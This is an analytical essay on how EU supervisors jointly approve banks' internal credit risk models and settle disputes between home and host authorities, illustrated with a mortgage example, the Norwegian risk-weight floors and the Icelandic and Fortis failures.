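A supervisor that does not respond is treated as agreeing that the application is complete, but not as approving the model. The European Commission does not explain the difference in its preamble, but a plausible reason is that a mistake about approval has more serious consequences. A host that overlooks a gap in the application can still ask for the missing information later, whereas if an unanswered email counted as approval, the host would have to apply the result to a bank whose failure it might one day have to deal with.

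The drawback of this protection is that a slow or understaffed authority can prevent a joint decision by not replying. But if the six months run out, the consolidating supervisor can eventually take the decision alone, so the model may still be approved without the host's agreement.

After receiving all the agreements, the consolidating supervisor attaches them to the decision, sends the full document to the other supervisors, and informs the bank. It also explains how the authorities will put the decision into effect through national permissions, where their law requires them. The supervisor in B discusses the decision with the subsidiary there where appropriate. From the date set in the decision, the subsidiary can use the model to calculate its requirement, provided it has met the conditions.

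### The annex from outside the EU

The EU supervisors also need to know whether the model works in country D, because the loans there count toward the group's consolidated requirement. The consolidating supervisor may therefore invite D's supervisor to help with the assessment if that supervisor belongs to the college, the group operates in D, and the group intends to use the model for loans there. The two authorities agree on how much D's supervisor will be involved.

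D's supervisor sends its contribution to the consolidating supervisor, which attaches it as an annex to its own assessment report. The consolidating supervisor must tell B and C how D's supervisor is involved and how much its report relies on the contribution. It may not show B's report to D's supervisor unless B expressly agrees. D's supervisor has no equivalent of the written agreement, because the Commission's definition of the authorities that must agree covers only supervisors in EU member states.

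D's supervisor therefore mostly supplies knowledge for a decision that others make, and that decision does not bind it. If the subsidiary in D needs approval under D's law to use the model for its own capital requirement, it must get that approval separately. Banks responding to the EBA's consultation complained that supervisors outside the EU may have different requirements for the same models, which adds to the banks' work, and they asked for clearer guidance. The EBA replied that the regulation already encourages cooperation with these supervisors, and that it could not align the requirements themselves through procedural rules.

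### How long approval takes in practice

Banks also told the EBA that final approval can come several years after they first apply, by which time the data behind the model may be out of date. They asked for a six-month limit in the procedural rules. The EBA replied that the CRR already has one, and acknowledged that the process is complex, with on-site inspections, follow-up questions and extensive coordination within and between authorities.

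The banks and the EBA may both be right. The six months begin only when the application is complete, so a bank may wait much longer than six months after its first submission even if the supervisors meet their deadline. Still, the complaint is weak evidence about joint decisions. The EBA received only three responses, the respondents had an interest in faster approval, and they were discussing model approvals generally, including those that need no joint decision.

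There appears to be no readily available data on how many model decisions EU supervisors take jointly, or how long they take on average. The nearest figure is the European Central Bank's count of its on-site investigations of internal models. ECB (2026) reported 74 in 2025, and said that banks' requests for initial approvals or material changes triggered more than 90% of them, or at least 67. Some of these concerned groups for which the ECB needs another supervisor's agreement, but others presumably did not, so the figure indicates one large authority's workload rather than the number of joint decisions.

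### Changes to an approved model

Banks revise their models after approval as they collect new data, correct errors and replace methods, often because supervisors order them to. If a change is material, the bank must apply for permission again, and the supervisors follow the same steps as for a new model.

Only the consolidating supervisor and the supervisors of the banks affected by the change take part. The timetable must be proportionate to the change. If the change affects banks in only one country, the supervisors must keep the time allotted to the consolidating supervisor to a minimum. For a change that affects only the subsidiary in B, B's supervisor would do most of the work, and A's supervisor would have a short time to review it.

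Much depends on which changes count as material. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) proposes new criteria. Under both the existing rules and the draft, the bank puts each change into one of three classes, which differ in what the supervisors can do. The draft would move many changes out of the top class. The main results for credit risk models would be as follows.

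| What the bank must do | Examples under the 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Obtain permission | Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network; switching from external credit ratings to the bank's own default records |
| Notify supervisors at least two months beforehand | Adding or removing years of data beyond the yearly update; changing the borrower characteristics in the model, if this does not fundamentally alter the ranking; removing a validation test |
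| Notify supervisors afterwards, at least once a year | Adding the latest year's data; making a validation test stricter |

A change in the lower two classes is still material, and needs permission, if it cuts the risk-weighted amount by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for all the credit risk of the EU parent's consolidated group. A smaller cut of at least 5% for those loans requires advance notice. Increases do not count, except that a bank extending a model to a large new set of loans faces a separate test.

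The EBA's main reason is that banks' applications have taken up too much of supervisors' time and determined what they work on, leaving them less capacity to investigate weaknesses they have noticed themselves. A bank that corrects a flaw in its model may also have to wait for permission to use the correction. The EBA refused banks' request to exempt changes that supervisors had ordered. It also declined to exempt frequent updates to machine-learning models, reasoning that credit risk should not normally change fast enough to need them.

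The EBA considered relying on the percentage thresholds alone, but rejected this because about 70% of the changes classed as material in the previous three years would no longer have been. Thresholds based on current figures also would not catch a new method that leaves the capital requirement almost unchanged today but can behave very differently in the next recession.

### What a host supervisor would lose

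A change that is no longer classed as material needs no permission, and so no joint decision. The host supervisor loses the right to withhold its agreement. It still gets two months' notice, during which supervisors can object to the classification or to the change itself, and they can take measures against a notified change later. But the bank no longer needs their agreement and can make the change unless they object.

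The mortgage example shows how much could depend on this. Suppose the model covers only the €10bn of home loans in B and has an approved PD of 1.0%. The bank drops some of the crash years from its data, and the estimate falls to 0.8%. The capital requirement goes down from €200.5m to about €172.6m, a cut of just under 14%. Removing years of data would no longer be material in itself, and the cut is below the 15% threshold. If the change triggered no other test, the bank would only have to give notice. (According to the EBA, banks have probably been treating such changes as material until now, although the wording of the existing rules is not entirely clear.)

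The thresholds are even less sensitive to a change in one country when the model covers many. Suppose the same model covers €10bn of home loans in each of ten countries, with a PD of 1.0% and an LGD of 20% throughout, giving a total requirement of €2,005m. If the bank then recalculates PD for country B alone and halves it, the requirement there falls by 38%, or €76m, but the total falls by only 3.8%. That is well below the 15% threshold. It is also below the 1.5% threshold for the group if these home loans make up less than about two fifths of the group's risk-weighted amount for credit risk.

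Neither threshold measures the effect on a single subsidiary. This mattered less when the list of changes that always need permission was long. With a shorter list, B's supervisor would depend more on the remaining tests of substance, and the bank itself sets the level for some of these. For example, it decides how large a shift of borrowers between grades must be to count as fundamental.

The Commission has to endorse the draft before it becomes law. In June 2026 the EBA still listed it as not yet applicable.

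### The ECB's faster route

In March 2026 the European Central Bank announced a faster procedure for changes that need permission. Under it, from 1 October 2026, a bank the ECB supervises can normally start using a material change to a credit risk model shortly after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control function must first credibly confirm that the revised model meets the legal requirements and that the bank is ready to use it. The ECB can still insist on an investigation before the change takes effect in sensitive cases.

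To limit the risk of approving a bad model, the ECB plans to keep risk weights at or above 98% of their current level until it has carried out an on-site investigation. If the bank in the example halved its PD in B and the model covered only B, its requirement would fall from €200.5m to €196.5m at first, and to €124.7m only if the investigation went well. A bank that extends a model to new loans gets no reduction before the investigation.

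The cap applies only to changes that need the ECB's approval. If the Commission adopts the EBA's draft as it stands, a bank that cut its requirement by 14% through a change that needed only notice could keep the whole reduction after two months, while a bank that cut it by 16% would get only a 2% reduction until the ECB had inspected the model.

The ECB did not explain in its announcement how the faster route works when a supervisor outside its system must also agree. Article 20 has not changed, so if an Austrian group wanted to revise a model that its Hungarian subsidiary also used, the ECB would presumably still need the Hungarian supervisor's written agreement to the quick approval and the cap. The Hungarian supervisor would then have to decide whether to allow the model to be used in Hungary before anyone had inspected it on site.

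## Who decides when the supervisors disagree

If the Hungarian supervisor refused to agree to the ECB's faster route, the ECB could wait out the six months and then decide alone. A host supervisor can refuse to sign a joint decision on any shared model, but refusing does not by itself keep the model out of use, even in its own country.

### The default decision

Under Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), the CRR, the consolidating supervisor makes the decision itself if the supervisors have not reached a joint decision within six months. It must give full reasons and take into account the views and reservations the other supervisors expressed during that period.

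In the mortgage example, B's supervisor prefers a PD of 1.0% to the bank's 0.5%. A's supervisor has to address that objection in the decision if B's supervisor made it in its assessment report, but not if B's supervisor first raises it in month seven.

The European Commission gave the consolidating supervisor one month to decide, unless someone had involved the EBA. The default decision must contain the same items as a joint decision where they apply, including the results for each bank, any conditions and the timetable for meeting them. A's supervisor could therefore still impose a condition that B's supervisor had asked for. The European Commission did not change these rules when it amended the procedure in 2025.

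The other supervisors must then recognise the decision as determinative and apply it, whether it approves or refuses the model. A's supervisor can even refuse a model that B and C would both have accepted. B's supervisor keeps its separate power to set liquidity requirements for how much ready money the subsidiary must have to meet withdrawals. That power may be useful to B, but it can't correct a capital requirement that is too low.

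### Advice from the EBA

Any host supervisor can require the consolidating supervisor to consult the EBA, and the consolidating supervisor can also do so on its own initiative. The EBA's advice is not binding, but if A's supervisor departs from it, it must explain why in its decision.

This constraint is mild but probably of some use. If the EBA advised that the bank's default data were too short, A's supervisor would have to explain any disagreement in a document that the bank and every host supervisor would read.

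The Commission drafted the timing rules badly. One paragraph of its regulation requires the consultation once the six months have passed without agreement, but the next allows extra time for a decision only if the consultation took place within the six months. A host that wants the advice to influence the decision should therefore ask for it before the six months end.

With the timetable from the earlier example, in which the joint decision is due on 1 November, the deadlines are as follows.

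| Position on 1 November | When A's supervisor must decide |
|---|---|
| Nobody has involved the EBA | By 1 December |
| A's supervisor has already asked the EBA for advice | Within one month of receiving the advice |
| A supervisor has referred the dispute for binding mediation | Within one month of the EBA's decision, which is itself due within a month |

### Binding mediation

Binding mediation is the stronger option for a host. A supervisor refers the dispute to the EBA under Article 19 of the EBA's founding regulation. The consolidating supervisor must then wait for any decision the EBA takes before making its own, and must follow the EBA's decision.

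The referral must reach the EBA before the six months end and before the supervisors reach a joint decision. A host must therefore choose whether to refer the dispute before it sees the default decision. If B's supervisor lets the deadline pass because it expects a compromise in the first week of November, it can no longer refer the case if A's supervisor then approves the bank's original estimate.

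The current text of Article 19 covers disagreement with another authority's action, proposed action or inactivity, so B's supervisor can object to a draft (Better Regulation, *Article 19 Settlement of disagreements between competent authorities in cross-border situations*). The EBA may start mediation on its own initiative only where other EU legislation provides for it. Article 20 of the CRR mentions only referrals by supervisors, so a host supervisor probably cannot count on the EBA to step in without a referral.

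Under the European Banking Authority's *Decision on Settlement of Disagreements Rules of Procedure* (2020), the Authority's Chairperson first checks the request and must refuse it if it is unsubstantiated, abusive or outside the scope of Article 19. The Chairperson then acts as mediator and can require the supervisors to supply information and attend meetings. For internal models, the six months of the joint procedure count as the conciliation period, so a host that refers its case on the last day leaves hardly any time for mediation.

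If mediation fails, the Chairperson may propose an independent panel. Its members may not represent either side or have an interest in the dispute, and they must declare this in writing. The panel can question the supervisors and outside experts. It tells both sides when it intends to propose a decision, gives them time to comment, and sends its proposal to the EBA's Board of Supervisors, along with any member's dissenting view.

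The Board makes the final decision. Its voting members are the heads of the national bank supervisors, while the ECB has a seat without a vote. They must act in the interest of the EU as a whole, but most of them run authorities that are home supervisors of some banks and hosts of others. A ruling in favour of B's supervisor may therefore set a precedent that helps or hurts their own authorities in later disputes.

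If a supervisor ignores the Board's decision and the bank is then in breach of rules that apply to it directly, which include most of the CRR, the Board can order the bank itself to comply.

### Extra capital follows a different rule

Supervisors take a joint decision on extra capital each year under Article 113 of the CRD. The consolidating supervisor and the hosts have four months to agree. If they fail, the consolidating supervisor sets the requirement for the group as a whole, and each host sets the requirement for the subsidiary it supervises.

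The procedures are otherwise similar. Each authority must give reasons and consider the others' views. They can ask the EBA for advice, and any of them can refer the dispute for binding mediation before the four months end.

The defaults probably differ because capital can be divided between companies and a model cannot. The subsidiary in B can have an extra capital requirement of 3% and the subsidiary in C one of 1% without contradiction. But if each host supervisor made the final decision on the model, the bank could again have to run a separate version in every country.

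Article 20 of the CRR supports this reading. It also covers the liquidity question of whether a bank may make more favourable assumptions than usual about money moving between it and other companies in the group. If the supervisors cannot agree on that, the subsidiary's own supervisor decides, so the legislators did not simply prefer home supervisors. They seem to have let host supervisors decide where one subsidiary could workably be given a separate answer and its safety was directly at stake.

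### How the default changes the bargaining

The default decision affects the outcome even when the supervisors agree, because each compares an offer with what would happen if the talks failed.

In the mortgage example, the subsidiary's capital requirement is €124.7m under the bank's estimate and €200.5m under the host's. Suppose A's supervisor wants the lower figure, B's wants the higher one, and neither cares about anything else. If B's supervisor could not appeal, it would know that the requirement would be €124.7m if they failed to agree. A's supervisor would have no reason to offer more, and B's would gain nothing by refusing that figure.

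Now suppose B's supervisor can go to the EBA, and both supervisors believe there is a 30% chance that the EBA will uphold B's figure and a 70% chance that it will uphold A's. The requirement they expect from a dispute is

0.3 × €200.5m + 0.7 × €124.7m = €147.4m

The supervisors would settle at about €147m, because B's would reject anything lower and A's would reject anything higher. This corresponds to a PD of roughly 0.64%. The right to appeal has raised the requirement by €23m, although nobody has used it.

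If the law gave the host the default decision on models, as it does on extra capital, A's supervisor would be the one to appeal. With the same 30% chance of success, the expected result would be about €178m.

| Who decides if talks fail | No appeal | 30% chance that an appeal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Home supervisor | €125m | €147m |
| Host supervisor | €200m | €178m |

This simplification assumes that the supervisors agree on the odds, value a gamble at its average result, and lose nothing from a dispute. It also assumes that the EBA must choose one of the two figures, that A's supervisor ignores B's objections when deciding alone, and that B's supervisor has no other way to raise the requirement.

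Relaxing some of these assumptions shows when talks are likely to fail. If each supervisor would accept a result €5m worse to avoid a dispute, both would agree to any figure from about €142m to €152m. But if B's supervisor thinks it has a 50% chance of winning an appeal and A's supervisor thinks that chance is 10%, B's expects a result of €163m and A's expects €132m. No figure then suits both unless they would together give up at least €30m to avoid the dispute.

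The output floor reduces the amount in dispute between the supervisors. In the earlier illustration, the subsidiary's requirement could not fall below €174m, whatever the model's estimate. A 30% chance of success would then raise the expected requirement only to about €182m.

Supervisors are not supposed to haggle over a PD, because they have to give reasons, and they can't justify a figure just because it is halfway between their positions. They would more plausibly bargain over conditions, such as how many crash years the bank must add to its data. Who decides if they can't agree still matters there, because A's supervisor can refuse a condition and impose its own version a few weeks later. B's supervisor can offer some things in return, including its knowledge of local borrowers and its cooperation in next year's capital decision, where it decides for the subsidiary it supervises if they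 can't agree.

### What the EBA has decided so far

The EBA has rarely had to impose a settlement. The European Commission reviewed the early record in a report reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2017)661* (2017). The agency had received nine requests for mediation since its creation, and all nine had ended in agreement. Three were for binding mediation and six for non-binding mediation, in which the agency only helps the parties to agree. The Commission thought this limited experience seemed to show that mediation could encourage joint decisions.

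That is possible, but there may also have been only nine requests in more than six years because hosts thought an appeal hopeless or feared for their relations with the home supervisor. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because the proceedings are secret until the dispute is settled, and the EBA does not name the parties to a successful conciliation in its internal reports unless they consent.

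The first binding decisions came in 2018 and concerned resolution plans, which authorities prepare in case a bank fails. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that plans for the failure of the euro area's largest banks, disagreed with the National Bank of Romania about the plans for two banking groups with Romanian subsidiaries. According to the European Banking Authority's *Decision on the Settlement of a Disagreement*, the Romanian authority asked for mediation on 16 March. The European Banking Authority tried to find a settlement, failed, and published its decisions on 18 June.

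Neither side won outright. The European Banking Authority's *EBA issues first binding mediation decision between the SRB and the NBR* (2018) explains that both authorities had to do more work on whether the obstacles they had identified were serious enough to prevent an orderly resolution. If they concluded that their preferred plan was not feasible and credible, they had to consider variants of it. They also had to report to the EBA every quarter.

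The other published case was simpler. A bank had moved from the Belgian deposit guarantee scheme to the Spanish one, and the two schemes disagreed about the bank's contributions. Mondo Visione's *EBA Settles Disagreement Between The Spanish And Belgian Deposit Guarantee Schemes* (2023) reports that the EBA told the Belgian scheme to transfer the last contribution it had received from the bank.

These are the only binding decisions listed on the European Banking Authority's *Mediation* page. Neither concerns an internal model or a dispute between two bank supervisors in the ordinary sense. The agency says its mediation has mainly concerned supervisory measures and joint decisions on subjects such as capital and liquidity.

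Two cases are too few to estimate anyone's chances. But a dispute over default data looks more like the Romanian case than the Belgian one, because it depends on technical judgement and incomplete evidence. If the EBA treated it the same way, it would tell the supervisors in A and B to test the data again rather than choose between 0.5% and 1.0%. B's supervisor might gain time and better evidence from that, but it should not expect to get its €200m.

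The 30% in the bargaining example is therefore invented. The European Commission's later review, *On the operation of the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs)* (2022), found that the EBA and its two sister agencies might not be making full use of all their tools. The Commission proposed no new general powers and encouraged the agencies to use the ones they had.

### Appeals and courts

A supervisor that loses in binding mediation can challenge the EBA's decision. *Law and Practice of Financial Appeal Bodies* (Lamandini and Ramos Muñoz, 2020) describes the specialised bodies that carry out the first legal review of decisions by EU financial agencies. A joint Board of Appeal hears cases against the EBA and its sister agencies, an Administrative Board of Review examines ECB decisions, and an Appeal Panel hears cases against the SRB. The Board of Appeal can confirm an EBA decision or send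 it back, but cannot write a new one. The case can then go to the EU courts.

Where a bank can challenge a decision on its model depends on which authority made the decision. The EU courts hear challenges to ECB decisions, and the Swedish courts hear challenges to the Swedish supervisor's decisions. When supervisors carry out a single decision through separate national permissions, courts in two jurisdictions may receive complaints about the same model.

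Resolution authorities have already faced similar problems. In the SRB Appeal Panel's *Decision Case 4/2024* (2025), the appellant had challenged a joint decision. In the Panel's *Decision Case 6/2024* (2025), it considered proceedings in which national and EU authorities both had a part. It held that a decision on the national part, even a temporary one, was relevant to its own case, because national and European remedies should together form a complete system. That principle is helpful, but it does not settle which court will make the final decision on a bank's probability of default (PD).

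It is less clear whether B's supervisor could challenge a default decision by A's supervisor in court. Article 20 provides for referral to the EBA but does not mention lawsuits. If the ECB made the decision, B's government could ask the EU courts to annul it, because member states can challenge EU acts without showing that the acts affect them individually.

Even then, judges generally check whether the authority followed the procedure, got its facts right, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors of judgement, rather than estimating default rates themselves. B would have a better case if A's supervisor had not answered its objection than if the answer had been unconvincing. This is another reason for a host to put its reservations in writing, with evidence, before the six months end.

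### When a host thinks the model is too lenient

Suppose B's supervisor has lost the argument, and the subsidiary is using a PD of 0.5%. B's supervisor can still ask for extra capital under Article 113, which lets it decide for its own subsidiary if the supervisors can't agree. To reach the capital requirement it wanted, it would need to add €76m to the existing €125m.

That would be a large addition, and A's supervisor would object that B was undoing a decision B had a legal duty to apply. A's supervisor could refer the matter to the EBA too. B's position would be stronger if it could show that the approved model left something out, such as evidence that arrived after the approval. In exceptional circumstances, a host can make a reasoned written request to update the capital decision before the next yearly one, and it may settle the update with the consolidating supervisor alone.

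B's government can also act on all mortgages in the country at once, as Norway has done. Norway is outside the EU but applies the EU's bank rules through the European Economic Area agreement. Its supervisor can use binding mediation, although the request goes through the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces those rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

Under Article 458 of the CRR, a government can tighten certain requirements when it sees a threat to its financial system. Norway has used it since the end of 2020 to set a floor under the average risk weight that banks with IRB models apply to Norwegian home loans. The floor started at 20%. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, records Norway's decision to raise it to 25% from 1 July 2025. *Change to risk weight floors*, from the Norwegian bank DNB, gives 31 December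 2026 as the end date. DNB estimated that the increase would lower its main capital ratio by about 0.7 percentage points.

The Norwegian finance ministry reasoned much as B's supervisor does. According to an EBA opinion published by RegAlert, it estimated PD and LGD from data that emphasized the property crisis of the 1990s. Using these estimates in the IRB formula produced risk weights of 23% to 29%, and the ministry chose a figure near the middle.

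In the mortgage example, a PD of 0.5% gives the subsidiary's loans an average risk weight of about 15.6%, and a PD of 1.0% gives about 25.1%. With a 25% risk-weight floor, the €10bn of loans would have a risk-weighted amount of €2.5bn and a capital requirement of €200m. B would get almost exactly what it wanted, and the bank could keep its model and its PD of 0.5%.

None of this proves that Norway's supervisor had lost an argument with a home supervisor. The floor also applies to Norwegian banks, and only one of the subsidiaries it covered had a parent in the EU. Sweden has a 25% floor for its own mortgages, even though its supervisor is the home supervisor of large Swedish banks and examines their models itself. RegAlert's *Opinion of the EBA on measures in accordance with Article 458* (2025) reports that the EBA did not object to Sweden extending that floor but warned against overlap with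 other requirements. Both countries seem to doubt that models in general capture the risk of a housing crash.

B's supervisor may distrust only one bank's model, but a floor also raises the requirement for every other IRB bank whose average risk weight is below it, including a bank whose loans really are safer. The government has to justify the floor on the grounds of a risk to the whole financial system and renew it when it expires. A&O Shearman's *EBA issues opinion on Norway's measure of risk weight floor increase* (2025) describes how Norway had to notify its latest change and the EBA then issued an opinion on it.

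The greatest difficulty is with branches. Foreign banks that lend in Norway through a branch, or directly from abroad, meet the floor only if their home countries choose to apply it. Norway asked other countries to do so, and Sweden agreed, as Finansinspektionen's *FI reciprocates the Norwegian risk weight floors* reports. (Finansinspektionen is the Swedish supervisor.)

Home countries can also limit the effect of a host's measure. Norway has a separate systemic risk buffer, an extra layer of capital against risks to the whole economy. In 2023 the Finnish supervisor, FIN-FSA, decided that Finnish banks need to meet only the higher of the Norwegian and Finnish buffers, because both address the same loans. If the buffers were 4% and 3%, a bank would need 4% instead of 7%. Finland rather than Norway made this decision, though it may well be sensible.

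### The case for letting the home supervisor decide

Supporters of the present rule can point to what would happen if every host had a veto. If a group has subsidiaries in ten countries, and each host has an independent 5% chance of refusing a given model, the chance that at least one refuses is about 40%. Each host could also demand a concession in return for its signature.

Somebody has to make a single decision, and the home supervisor is a reasonable choice. It is responsible for the group's consolidated requirement, has received all the assessment reports, and usually supervises the people who built the model. The six-month deadline also means the bank eventually gets an answer.

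Hosts can accept most of this and still object that the authority that makes the final decision does not bear all the consequences. Singh (2020) similarly argues in *European Cross-Border Banking and Banking Supervision* that when home authorities have wide discretion over failing banks, their decisions may not properly reflect the host's interests.

Giving reasons does not solve that problem, because A's supervisor can take an objection seriously and still give it too little weight. Binding mediation might, but hosts have no published decision on a model to rely on. A more practical remedy is for B's supervisor to seek more capital for the subsidiary separately, since A's supervisor makes the final decision only on the model. This division of authority seems fair when B's supervisor has the staff and data to make its case.

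The division protects B much less if B's supervisor has two model specialists and the bank has two hundred, and not at all if the bank turns the subsidiary into a branch.

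## How supervisory colleges have failed

In autumn 2008 British and Dutch authorities learned that a host can do little about a foreign bank's branch. That same autumn the Belgian and Dutch governments divided Fortis, which had large subsidiaries in both countries, even though their supervisors had worked together for years. Later failures have mostly been less dramatic. Papers arrive the day before a meeting, host supervisors say little, and home supervisors can have reasons not to pass on bad news.

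### Iceland: branches beyond the hosts' control

Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, so its banks could open branches in EU countries under their Icelandic licences. According to *Lessons from a Collapse of a Financial System*, this right rested on the explicit assumption that home regulators exercised adequate controls. The banks grew far beyond what the country could support. During 2008 the banking system reached about ten times Iceland's yearly economic output, partly because the króna fell, which raised the value in krónur of foreign assets and debts.

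One of the banks, Landsbanki, used foreign branches to collect deposits from British and Dutch savers through an online account called Icesave. When the banks collapsed in October 2008, the Icelandic government promised to protect deposits in Iceland but not those in foreign branches. The British and Dutch governments compensated the savers and then argued with Iceland for years about who should pay.

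The hosts had depended on the Icelandic supervisor for most of what mattered. After the collapse, Iceland asked Jännäri, a retired head of the Finnish supervisor, to assess its rules and practices, including those on liquidity management, loans to connected persons, large exposures, cross-ownership, and the fitness of owners and managers (Jännäri 2009). Most of these concern the whole bank, so a host cannot assess them from a branch's books. The official Icelandic inquiry concluded that the failure was caused mainly by the way the banks operated (Special Investigation Commission, *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks*, 2010).

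Hosts also had trouble acting on any doubts. In *De bevoegdheden van De Nederlandsche Bank inzake Icesave*, the law professors de Moor-van Vugt and du Perron (2009) examined for the Dutch finance ministry what powers the Dutch central bank had over Icesave. The de Larosière Group, an expert panel that reviewed EU financial supervision, concluded in February 2009 that hosts in general relied heavily on the home supervisor's judgement and had no adequate way to challenge it.

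A college might have warned the hosts sooner. If the Icelandic supervisor had been required to explain each year how its deposit guarantee scheme would cover Icesave, the British and Dutch supervisors could hardly have missed the gap. But they would still have needed the power to stop the branches growing. By then Iceland could do little either, and a college would not have given it more money for a rescue. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) argues that the banks had become too big for their home country to supervise effectively or to rescue.

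The de Larosière Group proposed letting a host ask whether the home country's deposit guarantee scheme had enough money for depositors in the host country. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the host would be able to curb the branch's expansion from the start. The group also recommended binding mediation, and wanted all EU countries to give depositors the same high protection, preferably from funds that banks had paid into in advance.

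EU legislators took up some of this. They created binding mediation, though no host has yet used it in a published case of this kind. They also gave supervisors of significant branches a place in the college, but no vote on capital.

Deposit guarantee schemes must now test whether they could cope with a bank failure. The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence 2025* (2026) includes a review of how seven national schemes run these tests. Five could fully or largely show that they had performed all the core tests with realistic assumptions. One had never simulated a payout from start to finish, and another had several important shortcomings. The EBA graded the tests rather than the schemes' ability to pay, but a host worried about another Icesave would want to know which two schemes had these problems.

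### Fortis: shared information, separate judgements

Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch banking and insurance group with substantial subsidiaries in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Belgian supervisor was its lead supervisor. In 2007 Fortis joined Royal Bank of Scotland and the Spanish bank Santander in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and dividing it among themselves. Fortis then struggled to pay for its share. From June 2008 investors doubted that it could carry out its financing plans. Over the summer its share price fell, and its access to cash became a serious concern.

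In the last week of September institutional clients withdrew large deposits, other banks stopped lending to Fortis overnight, and it had to borrow from the National Bank of Belgium. According to *European Banking Union C* (Metrick 2019), the three governments quickly agreed to put money into the group together. But the Dutch government then nationalised the Dutch businesses. Belgium took over almost all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75% of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. A Brussels court suspended that sale in December because Fortis's shareholders had not voted on it, and the parties completed a renegotiated sale only in May 2009.

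The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that the Belgian and Dutch supervisors had a long-standing relationship and had shared information, so lack of contact does not explain this outcome. It also found that they assessed the situation differently and disagreed about how urgent it was. Two supervisors can draw different conclusions from the same file, as A's and B's supervisors do about default rates in the mortgage example, but they have months to argue about a model decision, while Fortis's supervisors had days.

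The supervisors also had few useful tools. Publicly taking formal measures against Fortis could have frightened away more depositors and allowed trading partners to end their contracts. Neither Belgian nor Dutch law let supervisors override the shareholders quickly to keep the financial system stable.

A modern college might have exposed the disagreement earlier, because its members would have had to write a common risk assessment and agree in advance how to handle an emergency. They had about three months in the summer of 2008 to notice that they saw the bank differently. But a college could not have decided who would pay, because supervisors do not control public money and finance ministries answer to their own taxpayers.

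In a non-binding memorandum of 2008, the governments had agreed to share the cost of a rescue based on the economic impact on each country and how the countries divided supervisory powers. These principles leave a great deal to settle over a weekend. Suppose a rescue costs €10bn, and country A has half of the group's assets but only 30% of its deposits. Country A would pay €5bn if the countries divided the bill by assets and €3bn if they divided it by deposits. The de Larosière Group recommended agreeing on more detailed criteria beforehand, and listed assets, deposits, revenue, payment flows and responsibility for supervision as candidates.

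Governments can agree even under pressure. A few days after the Fortis rescue broke down, Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed the borrowing of Dexia, a Belgian-French bank. Belgium took 60.5% of the guarantee, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. So the division of Fortis was not inevitable, but cooperation between its supervisors was not enough to prevent it.

The EU's main remedy was to reduce the number of authorities involved. A bank like Fortis, with its main subsidiaries in three euro-area countries, would now have the ECB as its only supervisor and the Single Resolution Board to plan for its failure. Elsewhere, national resolution authorities meet in their own colleges. The authorities have prepared more than they had in 2008, with written instructions for each step and draft announcements. But the EBA reports that they have not fully tested how they would coordinate and communicate,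 particularly across borders. In 2026 EU legislators gave the EBA the job of testing how well the authorities responsible for cross-border groups work together in a crisis.

### Colleges in ordinary years

By the end of 2009 the EU had 31 supervisory colleges. The EBA's predecessor, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, examined 17 of them. Their members answered a questionnaire about how each college worked, and a panel of other supervisors then judged the colleges in three areas. The Review Panel's *Report of the Peer Review on the Functioning of Supervisory Colleges* (2010) gives the results.

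| Area | Fully applied the requirements | Partly | Not satisfactorily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Assessing the group's risks | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning and coordinating supervision | 9 | 3 | 5 |

Seven colleges passed in all three areas, while the colleges for the National Bank of Greece and Royal Bank of Scotland failed in all three. Supervisors shared a lot at general meetings, but between meetings they tended to rely on bilateral contacts. They found joint planning hardest, and many of the supervisors who led colleges said so.

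The results measure procedure, so a college could pass on risk assessment if its members had a proper method for assessing risks together, even if they had misjudged the bank. Dexia's college was one of the seven that passed everything. In October 2011 Dexia ran short of funding again and the governments had to break it up.

Colleges then got more detailed rules and a regular observer, the EBA, which follows a small number of them closely, attends their meetings and comments on their work. In 2023 it introduced performance indicators, which cover cooperation, the quality of meetings and of documents such as risk assessments and joint decisions, and how well the college plans the steps towards those documents. The indicators are descriptive, so they don't give a score that can be tracked from year to year.

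EBA (2019) reviewed the 2018 cycle, when there were 68 active colleges. The EBA thought their procedures had matured enough for it to concentrate on what they produced. Most of the colleges it followed closely held more than the one physical meeting a year then required, and the reasoning in their capital decisions had improved significantly. In 2025 the EBA followed six colleges, attended nine of their meetings and rated cooperation as good overall. Organisation has clearly improved since 2010, when five of 17 colleges failed on planning, but several weaknesses have lasted.

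The simplest failure is that documents arrive late. In 2018 one college received the draft of its group risk assessment a day before the meeting. The EBA considers it good practice to send the draft at least a week ahead, since a host needs time to compare the group's figures with its own. Hosts often caused such delays by submitting their own contributions late. In 2025 some of the six colleges were still getting documents shortly before they met.

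Another weakness is that the home supervisor sometimes leads most of the exchange of information and most of the challenge, as the EBA found in 2025. In 2018 it had found home supervisors generally open to hosts' concerns and hosts generally active, although in some colleges supervisors did not really challenge one another. The two findings are hard to compare, so they don't show that hosts have become more passive. The EBA chose the later group of colleges partly for variety and partly because it expected some of them to have room for improvement, and six colleges are a small sample.

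A college can fail to look at the group as a whole even when its members meet their deadlines and talk readily with each other. Some of the group risk assessments in 2018 were little more than the national supervisors' separate findings put into one document. In 2025 members still mostly discussed the group's companies one at a time. For example, each supervisor might find the mortgage model slightly too optimistic in its own country and regard the error as minor. If they discuss each subsidiary separately, they may never notice that the errors all run in the same direction and that the group as a whole has too little capital.

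Some joint decisions get little discussion. Of the nine meetings the EBA attended in 2025, five dealt with risk assessments, three with recovery plans and only one with joint decisions on capital and liquidity. In some colleges, members settled parts of those decisions mainly in writing, after little discussion of the proposed figures at the risk assessment meeting. Written agreement gives a small authority time to consult its own specialists. But a host that gets a proposed figure by email does not hear the other hosts' objections, and it may agree to a figure that several of them privately doubt.

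### The models are missing from the evidence

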